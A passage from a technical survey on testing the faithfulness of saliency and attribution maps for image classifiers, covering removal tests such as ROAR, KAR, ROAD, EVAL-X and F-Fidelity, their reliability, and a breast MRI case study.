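There is also a case for accepting a network's output on a strange image. A network gives an output for every possible image, and its output for an image with grey squares is as much a fact about it as its output for an ordinary photograph. If black patches make it classify an image as a crossword puzzle, then it does respond to black patches. Rejecting that result because the image looks odd to people would make a test of faithfulness depend on plausibility.

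Wang and Wang criticise pixel flipping, but one of their experiments supports this argument. They altered the ImageNet validation photographs, too slightly for people to notice, so that an untrained, randomly initialised VGG-16 would label them correctly. The network classified 99.956 per cent of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 0.102 per cent of the originals. No person would consider these changes evidence for a label, but a faithful explanation of the network's answers would have to include them.

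The argument is stronger when altered inputs can occur in practice. An Android app that doesn't request a permission is still an ordinary app, so setting that permission to zero may produce a realistic input. Photos may also show partly hidden objects, but real obstructions rarely look like scattered grey pixels.

But what the network does with a patched image doesn't show which pixels supported its answer for the original photograph. In the flatworm example, blacking out the least relevant patches also changed the label. This shows that ResNet-50 responds to black patches, but not that it had used those parts of the photograph as evidence for "flatworm". That conclusion is safe only if the replacement itself has little effect. A random control can help check this if its holes have the same size and scatter as those the map produces. For Grad-CAM, that means removing connected regions at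 random, because removing randomly chosen single pixels makes the image strange in a different way.

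## Retraining or adapting the model before the test

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains new networks on the altered images to answer the objection that these images are out-of-distribution. Later researchers tried to get the same benefit without training a new network for every attribution method.

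### How ROAR works

1. Train a network on the intact images and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Choose a share, such as 50 per cent, and replace that share of each image's pixels with the dataset's mean colour, starting from the highest-ranked.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method.

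Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels and trained five networks for each combination of method, share and dataset. Including the reverse test described below, this took 540 altered datasets and so about 2,700 training runs. Few other teams have the computing resources for that. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five shares with three runs each. It uses the small images of CIFAR-10 because 120 training runs on ImageNet would have taken too long.

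Random removal gave the clearest evidence that retraining matters. When Hooker and colleagues replaced 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on such photographs reached 63.5 per cent. The photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the label, but the original network couldn't use it.

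The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Edge filter | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| VarGrad (with the gradient) | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 |

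The edge filter marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the network. Hooker and colleagues report that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random order at every share on all three datasets, but their figures show that guided backpropagation beat random order at the 10 per cent share on each dataset.

They also tested SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies of each image, and two variants. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance instead. Both variants beat random order by a wide margin, but plain SmoothGrad made the results for the gradient and Integrated Gradients even worse. With SmoothGrad applied to the gradient, removing the highest-ranked 90 per cent of pixels lowered accuracy on Birdsnap from 66.7 to 65.0 per cent.

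The treatment of signs probably explains part of this. If the scores are signed, the last 10 per cent of the ranking contains the most negative pixels, which may be as informative as the most positive ones. On Birdsnap, keeping only the top 10 per cent of SmoothGrad's ranking gave 64.6 per cent accuracy, almost the same as keeping only the bottom 10 per cent. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, so that only their size mattered, all three did slightly better than random order. The poor results in the table therefore apply to rankings by signed score, not to every use of these methods.

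### Keeping the top pixels instead

The reverse test, KAR or "keep and retrain", keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. It corresponds to removing the least relevant pixels first, but with retraining, and high accuracy indicates a good ranking.

KAR gave quite different results. With 10 per cent of the pixels kept, networks trained on ImageNet reached 70.4 per cent accuracy with Integrated Gradients and 71.0 per cent with guided backpropagation, compared with 63.6 per cent for random order. VarGrad with the gradient, which was among the best rankings under ROAR, reached only 53.4 per cent. VarGrad beat random order on Birdsnap and Food-101, but was again well behind Integrated Gradients.

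Hooker and colleagues preferred ROAR because the methods' results were closer together under KAR. They concluded that finding pixels worth keeping is easier than finding pixels whose removal does the most damage. But spreading the methods' results further apart doesn't make a test more accurate. Someone who had run only KAR would have recommended Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, two of the methods that scored below chance under ROAR.

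### A new network can use other evidence

ROAR computes the attributions for one network but measures the accuracy of new networks trained on the altered images. In the wolf and husky example, the original classifier relied on snow. If a tester removed the snow from every photograph and trained a new network, it could learn to tell the animals apart by their faces. Its accuracy might hardly fall, and a map that correctly highlighted the snow would then get a poor score.

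Redundant features, such as $a$ and $b$ in the earlier $\max(a,b)$ example, cause the same problem. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed. They therefore measure accuracy after removing several different shares of the features, expecting redundancy to show up as a late, sharp drop. They also warn that a random ranking can beat the best possible one when a model ignores some of its inputs, as very small decision trees do. The remedy in that case is to recompute the attributions after each retraining.

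Their demonstration on artificial data shows how far the two questions can differ. They generated 16 features, only four of which depended on the label, and fitted a linear model. They removed the other twelve features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all twelve were gone. They considered the result with retraining correct.

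However, the original model did use the twelve features. All 16 features shared a noise term about ten times as large as the signal, and a linear model can use features that contain only noise to cancel the noise in the others. In a two-input version, one input is signal plus noise, the other is the same noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second input carries no information about the label, but setting it to zero puts the noise back into the output. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the model depended on these features, and ROAR correctly showed that the label could be predicted without them.

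### Reading the class from the shape of the hole

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out another weakness of ROAR: the retrained network can see where pixels are missing. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* develops this point with information theory. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information about the class in the altered image is then

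$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The first term, which the test should measure, is what the remaining pixels reveal once the mask is known. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask adds once the altered image is known. It is zero if the holes are plainly visible, because the mask can then be read off the image.

Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so the test replaces the object with a grey patch. The remaining pixels contain no information about the side, but the patch is on the same side as the object was. In bits, the sum is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$, so a retrained network can still answer perfectly, and the good map gets the worst possible ROAR score. If the fill matched the background exactly, the sum would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and accuracy would fall to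 chance, as it should.

In KAR, the leak raises a map's score instead of lowering it. If a useless map caused pixels to be removed from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other, a retrained network would classify every image correctly by where the pixels were missing.

The leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. A second small network could identify almost without error which pixels had been replaced by a fixed colour. Retrained networks could therefore classify images from the holes, but the experiments did not measure how much they do so when pixels are also available. The leak may have contributed to SmoothGrad's poor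 ROAR results on Birdsnap.

### ROAD and the agreement between removal orders

The remedy in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* is a fill that is hard to spot, called noisy linear imputation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

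If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on one another, so the program solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect filled pixels from their exact averages.

The researchers compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, four based on Integrated Gradients and four on guided backpropagation. With the new fill, retraining hardly changed the ranking of the methods. The rank correlation between the results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. The researchers therefore dropped the retraining and named the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and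 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

They also wanted the same methods to come out best under both removal orders. The table gives the rank correlation between the two orders, including for inpainting with a generative network.

| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Noisy linear | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
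| Generative network | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, noisy linear imputation raised agreement from none to moderate. On the larger photographs of Food-101, it helped only with retraining. Without retraining, as in ROAD, agreement fell from 0.32 to −0.03. The researchers note that the methods' curves on Food-101 are very close together, so small differences can change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

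The results for the generative network don't fit well with the idea that leakage causes most of the disagreement. Its fill hid the mask even better than noisy linear imputation did, yet the two orders agreed less than they did with that method in three of the four columns. The network sometimes added patterns that weren't in the original photograph, which may have caused new disagreement. The case for dropping the retraining is stronger, since the rankings with and without it also correlated at 0.81 on Food-101 for both orders.

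### Compact holes and blurred maps

ROAR and ROAD both still favour maps that highlight one compact area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. Retrained networks still reached 71 per cent accuracy when half of each image was removed as scattered pixels, but only 28 per cent when half was removed as a single, randomly placed rectangle. With 90 per cent removed, the figures were 62 and 5 per cent. Neither kind of removal uses information about a model, but the rectangle would look like an excellent attribution if the tester compared it only with scattered pixels.

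This makes the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared less convincing. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels. The random baseline also removed scattered pixels, so part of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of the regions they removed.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several attribution methods and ran the tests again on three datasets. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect for one method on CIFAR-10. Blurring a map uses neither the image nor the model, so it can't add information about the model. But it could still improve the ranking by averaging out noise, so a better score doesn't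 prove that the test is wrong. The random rectangle is stronger evidence against the test because it contains no information about the model.

### EVAL-X and explanations that contain the answer

A network trained on one method's masks can learn what those masks reveal. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, avoid this with EVAL-X, a single evaluator network trained on random masks. In every training example, each feature has a 50 per cent chance of staying visible. The evaluator $q$ learns to predict the label $y$ from what remains:

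$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.5)} \big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\big].$$

Here $r$ is the random mask and $m(x,r)$ is the input with the features not selected by $r$ hidden. The masks are independent of the image, so the evaluator can't learn a link between a mask's shape and the class. After training, the tester shows the evaluator only the features that an explanation selects and measures its accuracy.

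Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X for explanation methods that train two networks together, one to select features and one to predict the label from them. The first network can learn to encode the label in its choice of features. On handwritten digits, a method called L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor still classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly. No single pixel contains enough information for that, so the predictor was relying on which pixel had been selected. With EVAL-X, accuracy was 11.4 per cent, about the same as random guessing. ROAR could learn the code because it trains on the selected pixels, including their positions.

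| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

INVASE also trains its two networks together. REAL-X, the researchers' own method, trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, so its good result partly follows from its design.

The set of features an explanation selects can also reveal the value of a feature it leaves out. In one artificial dataset, the sign of an eleventh feature decided whether the label depended on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. REAL-X always included the eleventh feature, but INVASE included it in only 41 per cent of cases, because its predictor could infer the sign from which of the other features were present.

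EVAL-X can also be unreliable on images unlike those it was trained on. A digit image has 784 pixels, and the random masks used in training leave about 392 visible and almost never fewer than 340. The evaluator therefore gets practically no training on images that show only one pixel or twenty pixels. Jethani and colleagues compared it with separate networks trained for particular sets of features and found similar results. Still, a low score for a very small selection may partly reflect the evaluator's lack of training on such images.

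### F-Fidelity and a limit on how much the test removes

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, keep the test within the range the network has practised. They continue the original network's training on inputs from which they have randomly removed up to a share $\beta$ of the features. One round of this fine-tuning serves every attribution method. For the test, they take the $s$ highest-ranked features, randomly remove a fraction of them, and record how much accuracy falls. A second score does the same with the lower-ranked features. The fraction removed from the top $s$ of $n$ features is

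$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha^{+}_{\mathrm{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha^{+}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the fraction the tester originally chose. With 1,000 features and $\beta = 0.1$, the test never removes more than 100. If $s$ is 500 and the tester chose one half, the test removes 100 features instead of 250. The limit controls how many features go missing, but not how they are arranged. Removing 100 patches from one corner still looks different from removing 100 across the whole image.

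The limit can also help estimate how many features matter. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 features are much more important than the rest and the attribution ranks them first. With a chosen fraction of one half, the test removes up to 75 of them as $s$ grows to 150. Once $s$ passes 200, the test removes only 100 features, and more and more of these are unimportant. At $s = 500$, only about 30 of the 100 are important. The score therefore rises until $s = 150$ and falls after $s = 200$. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but only for rankings that are already correct.

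To check the test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution, producing six versions from intact to fully random. A good test should rank these versions by the amount of noise. The table shows the rank correlation with the true order for ResNet image classifiers when the top-ranked features are removed. A correlation of −1 is perfect, and 1 means the order is exactly reversed.

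| Images and attribution | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR almost always ranked the noisier versions as better. Leakage is a plausible reason, since removing the clean map's top features leaves a compact hole that may reveal the class, and noise would break up its shape. F-Fidelity did best overall, but removing a random part of the top features worked equally well in three of the four cases without any fine-tuning. When the lower-ranked features were removed, all four tests recovered the true order on these images. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review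 sentences, even ordinary removal recovered the true order, whether the top-ranked or lower-ranked features were removed. Fine-tuning helped more on Boiler, a dataset of machine-sensor readings, where it raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.86 (1 is perfect) when the lower-ranked features were removed.

Recognising added noise is fairly easy because the six versions of one map differ only in quality. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients also differ in how compact their maps are, which affects the score by itself. The experiment also assumes that the original attribution was good. If it was no better than random, adding noise wouldn't make it worse, and there would be no true order to recover.

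### This model or the information in the data

*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features than a measurement of one particular model. In an extreme example from Song and colleagues, an input consists of two random bits, and the label is a copy of the first. A map that always highlights the first bit gets the best possible ROAR score, because the second bit does not help predict the label. The map would be the same even for a model that relied entirely on the second bit.

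Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn explanations of models for tabular data into predictors. They read from the explanation how the prediction changes with each feature, add up these effects and use the sum to predict new cases, without removing features or retraining the model. The tester can compare the sum with the model's outputs or with the true outcomes, depending on which of the two questions they want to answer. For the model $0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c$, the correct effects add up to the model itself, so the sum matches the model's outputs exactly. The approach suits tables because a column such as age means the same thing in every row, while a pixel in a given position can show different things in different images.

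| Test | What produces the measured output | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| ROAD | The original model | This model's response to the filled-in image |
| ROAR and KAR | New models, trained for each attribution method and share | Information about the label in the remaining pixels and the shape of the holes |
| EVAL-X | One evaluator, trained on random masks | Information about the label in the selected features |
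| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy of the original model | A close relative of this model that copes better with missing features |
| Selbæk and Hammer | A sum of the effects in the explanation | This model or the true outcome, depending on the comparison |

F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of the model on the true labels, so the copy may learn to rely on features that the original ignored. The more the fine-tuning changes the copy, the less the test result applies to the original.

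EVAL-X can also learn to predict a model's outputs instead of the true labels, which Jethani and colleagues allow for in their definitions. This ties the evaluation more closely to the model, but it still measures how much information the selected features carry about the output, not whether the model uses them. Suppose feature $b$ is always an exact copy of feature $a$, and the model reads only $a$. An evaluator that sees only $b$ can predict the model's output perfectly, so an explanation that selects $b$ scores as well as one that selects $a$, even though changing $b$ would not affect the model's output.

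## Whether the tests give consistent results

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes a detail that shouldn't matter. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which for removal tests is faithfulness. A reliable test isn't necessarily valid. For example, a test that always gave the best score to the most compact map would rank maps the same way every time, but the ranking wouldn't measure faithfulness. A valid test must be reliable, because a score that varies at random can't follow faithfulness closely. Researchers can check reliability without knowing the correct attributions.

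### One network and 10,000 small photographs

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their measures of reliability from psychological testing and treated each photograph as a separate rater of the attribution methods. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and it classified 86 per cent of the test photographs correctly. They compared four methods: sensitivity analysis, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (which is related to LRP and gives no negative scores) and a fast version of SHAP. They added an edge detector, which doesn't use the network, as a baseline.

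For each of the 10,000 test photographs, they removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one by one and computed the AOPC for both orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF). They replaced pixels with the dataset's mean colour in one set of runs and with random colours in another. They also computed Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's correlation score, for which they restored each pixel before removing the next.

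To measure how well the photographs agreed about the ranking of the methods, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the photographs' rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1, and random rankings give about 0.

Alpha is easiest to interpret with two methods and many photographs. If method A beats method B on a share $p$ of the photographs, the rankings from two photographs picked at random differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, compared with ½ if the rankings were random. Alpha is then $1 - 4p(1-p)$, or $(2p-1)^2$. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. To reach 0.65 with two methods, A would have to win on about nine photographs in ten.

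| Score | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation score | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha was 0.48, well below 0.65, and even that overstates how consistent the rankings were, because the edge detector did badly on MoRF for most photographs. Among the four real methods, the highest alpha was 0.37. With two methods, an alpha of 0.37 would mean that one of them won on 80 per cent of the photographs, and an alpha of 0.13 would mean that it won on 68 per cent.

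A low alpha isn't always caused by a flaw in the test. One method may really produce better maps than another for some photographs and worse maps for others, and methods of nearly equal quality will often change order in the ranking. Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores varied with the subject of the photograph. Frogs, for example, generally had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than other classes. Whatever the cause, the ranking for the whole dataset poorly predicted which method would score best on a new photograph.

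### A precise average and an uncertain map

The scores for individual photographs varied widely, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals around the average AOPC were very narrow. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and that uncertainty shrinks as the number of photographs grows.

Suppose method A's score is 0.02 higher than method B's on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the standard error is $0.2/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.002$, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.016 to 0.024. Method A is clearly better on average, but if the differences follow a normal distribution, it does better on only 54 per cent of the photographs. Testing more photographs would narrow the interval but leave the 54 per cent unchanged.

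The average can help someone choose a default method, but it is little help in judging whether a particular map is faithful, which is what matters to a person making a decision based on that map. Tomsett and colleagues note that earlier studies reported only averages and left out this variation.

### Why the two removal orders disagreed

The MoRF and LeRF rankings were roughly the reverse of each other. Gradient times input had the best MoRF score with the mean colour, and SHAP had the best with random colours. On LeRF, the two best were the edge detector, which ignores the network, and deep Taylor decomposition. SHAP was third and gradient times input was last.

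Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting those areas with the mean colour removes little useful information, which improves both methods' LeRF scores. Second, painting the pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves its shape visible, which worsens their MoRF scores. Random colours destroy edges more thoroughly, and both methods had better MoRF scores with them.

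The other reason is that LeRF starts by removing pixels with negative scores, which gradient times input and SHAP treat as evidence against the class. Removing them should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the photographs. On those, the probability could fall much further than it could rise. Both methods did worse than random order on LeRF over the full test set, but better than random on the 1,600 photographs where the network's confidence was at most 80 per cent.

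The researchers also measured whether photographs with high MoRF values had high LeRF values. The rank correlation was 0.11 for the edge detector, 0.16 for deep Taylor decomposition, 0.28 for sensitivity analysis, 0.53 for gradient times input and 0.77 for SHAP. They took this wide range as a sign that the two orders measure different things.

The high correlations between MoRF and LeRF scores aren't reassuring either. A high AOPC is good for MoRF but bad for LeRF. Unless the researchers reversed one of the signs, which they don't mention, a correlation of 0.77 means that photographs with good MoRF results tended to have bad LeRF results. A likely cause is that the network loses confidence easily on some photographs, whichever pixels are removed first. The symmetric relevance gain would cancel a drop common to both orders.

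All these results come from one small network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues use them to illustrate that removal tests can be unreliable, and recommend that other researchers run the same checks on their own models and data.

### Small and large disturbances

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) developed a more general check called MetaQuantus. They had seen the gradient rank first among three attribution methods on one faithfulness score and last on another, with the same network and data. They argue that without correct attributions nobody can establish which score is valid, but that a good score should at least stay about the same after a change too small to matter, and should change when something important does.

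They alter either the image or the network's weights. A change is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if the predicted class changes. For example, they multiply every weight by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 for a minor change, or 2 for a disruptive one. They then recompute the attributions and their scores, and average four results, each between 0 and 1:

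- how similar the scores are after a minor change, measured by the p-value of a statistical test;
- how often each attribution method keeps its place in the ranking after a minor change;
- how different the scores are after a disruptive change, measured by 1 minus the p-value;
- how often a disruptive change makes the score worse.

On ImageNet, with three attribution methods, pixel flipping had an average score of 0.698, and faithfulness correlation, which replaces random sets of features, had an average of 0.480. The difference came largely from how the tests ranked the methods. After minor changes to the images or weights, methods kept the same rank about 71 per cent of the time with pixel flipping and 34 per cent with faithfulness correlation. Three methods ranked at random would keep the same rank a third of the time, so the faithfulness correlation rankings were no more stable than chance.

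The overall averages are harder to interpret. If minor changes move the scores up and down only at random, the p-values will average about 0.5, so even a very reliable test may get only about 0.5 on the first item, as both tests did. The disruptive changes are also a weak check of pixel flipping. Its score is an area under the network's output curve, so scrambling the weights can change the score a lot even if the map stays the same. The ranking results are better evidence that pixel flipping is the more reliable of the two tests, but they don't show that it is valid.

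### Choosing settings to favour a method

MetaQuantus disturbs the image or the network and keeps the test's settings fixed. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, instead tested how far someone could change the result by choosing among settings that are all common in the literature. They allowed three step sizes, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and attributions with or without normalisation, which makes 18 combinations. They measured the area under the MoRF curve for LRP, the gradient and Kernel SHAP on four image datasets.

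On MNIST, changing only what replaced the removed pixels moved LRP from the worst area to the best. With uniform noise, LRP's area was 25.19 and the gradient had the best, 20.23. With blur, LRP's area was 19.31 and the gradient's was 22.96.

The researchers then searched for settings that favoured each method over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a dataset of small chest X-rays, they found such settings for all three. Lower scores are better within each row.

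| Settings | LRP | Gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Values in different rows aren't comparable because the areas seem to be sums over the removal steps. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 14 at a time takes 56 steps and removing 56 at a time takes only 14. The larger step size gives a smaller area for any map. This probably accounts for much of the improvement the researchers report when they optimise the settings for a single method.

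The manipulation didn't always succeed. On MNIST, the search could find settings that ranked LRP first, but none that ranked Kernel SHAP first. On ImageNet and on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the gradient ranked first under the usual settings and under all the settings the search selected.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks. Averaged over the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29 (standard deviation 0.14), Kernel SHAP 0.31 (0.31) and the gradient 0.41 (0.30), where lower is better. The differences between the methods are small compared with the variation.

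On ImageNet, the gradient had the best area in every comparison that the researchers list, yet the worst average rank over all the settings. If both results are correct, the other methods must have beaten it under settings that the search didn't select. Averaging also gives poor tests the same weight as good ones, and whoever chooses the settings can still influence the result.

### Properties that pixel flipping rewards

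Two reliable tests can also disagree because they reward different properties. Maeß and colleagues distinguish two such properties. An attribution method is stable if small changes in the model's outputs produce only small changes in the map, which usually means the map has little noise. It is sensitive to the target if it gives clearly different maps for different classes.

They compute the map for every class on one image, scale each map so that its scores add up to 1, and make the maps the columns of a matrix. They then calculate the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \ldots$, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Stability is $1/\sigma_1$, and sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Their product is the stability-sensitivity metric (SSM).

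| Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Singular values | Stability | Sensitivity | SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 5, 1 | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The maps in the second row are stable but identical for both classes. Those in the third row differ between the classes, but their large positive and negative scores nearly cancel, so a small change in one output can change the map a lot.

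Maeß and colleagues compared the SSM with pixel flipping on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 MNIST digits. They varied an LRP setting called $\gamma$, which controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. Intermediate values did better than the extremes on both measures, but the best value differed between them. On ImageNet, it was 0.04 for the SSM and 0.3 for pixel flipping. On MNIST, it was 0.04 for the SSM and 0.07 for pixel flipping.

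The researchers describe maps with $\gamma = 0.3$ as clean but not very specific to a class. These maps can still score well in pixel flipping because the test uses the map for only one class per image, so the score doesn't directly depend on whether the maps for other classes look the same. The setting with the best pixel-flipping score could therefore produce an unhelpful map for someone who wants to know why a network chose "three" over "eight".

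The SSM can't show which value is right because, unlike pixel flipping, it doesn't check the maps against the model's behaviour. If the two maps in the first row of the table swapped classes, each would highlight the wrong feature, but the singular values would stay the same.

### A breast MRI classifier

In medical imaging, a single map may matter a great deal. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested attribution methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The model classified 57 per cent of the 116 test scans correctly. The researchers argue that this modest accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, since an attribution should be faithful to a poor model too, but they acknowledge that the methods may rank differently on stronger models.

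Image patches were removed in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for random order and four of the saliency methods.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
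| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the ranking depends on the replacement less strongly than they conclude. The same two methods led in every column, and their confidence intervals overlapped each time. The gap between the methods and random order changed much more. With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as random order. The black value lay far outside the normal range of the scans, and the areas under the curves were close to one third, the average for a three-class model that gives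 the same answer whatever the scan shows. Attention masking separated the methods from random order much better. Poolpol and colleagues used it for their other experiments because they considered it the most principled way to remove a patch.

The researchers also warn against comparing maps that explain one class with maps that don't refer to any class. Attention weights show which patches the model attended to, but not which class each patch supported. To make the comparison fairer, they averaged the maps from the gradient-based methods over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights. They suggest that part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from using information about the class being explained. But the averaged versions also use the absolute values of the gradients, so the experiment doesn't isolate the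 effect of the class.

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the same average deletion area with attention masking, but their maps for scans without a lesion looked noticeably different. A radiologist who saw both maps could not use these averages to choose between them.

### What a report of a removal test should state

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, presented as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It covers the model, the output, the features, the baseline and the random seeds. It also calls for at least one measure of faithfulness, one measure of stability, and a check that the maps change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised.

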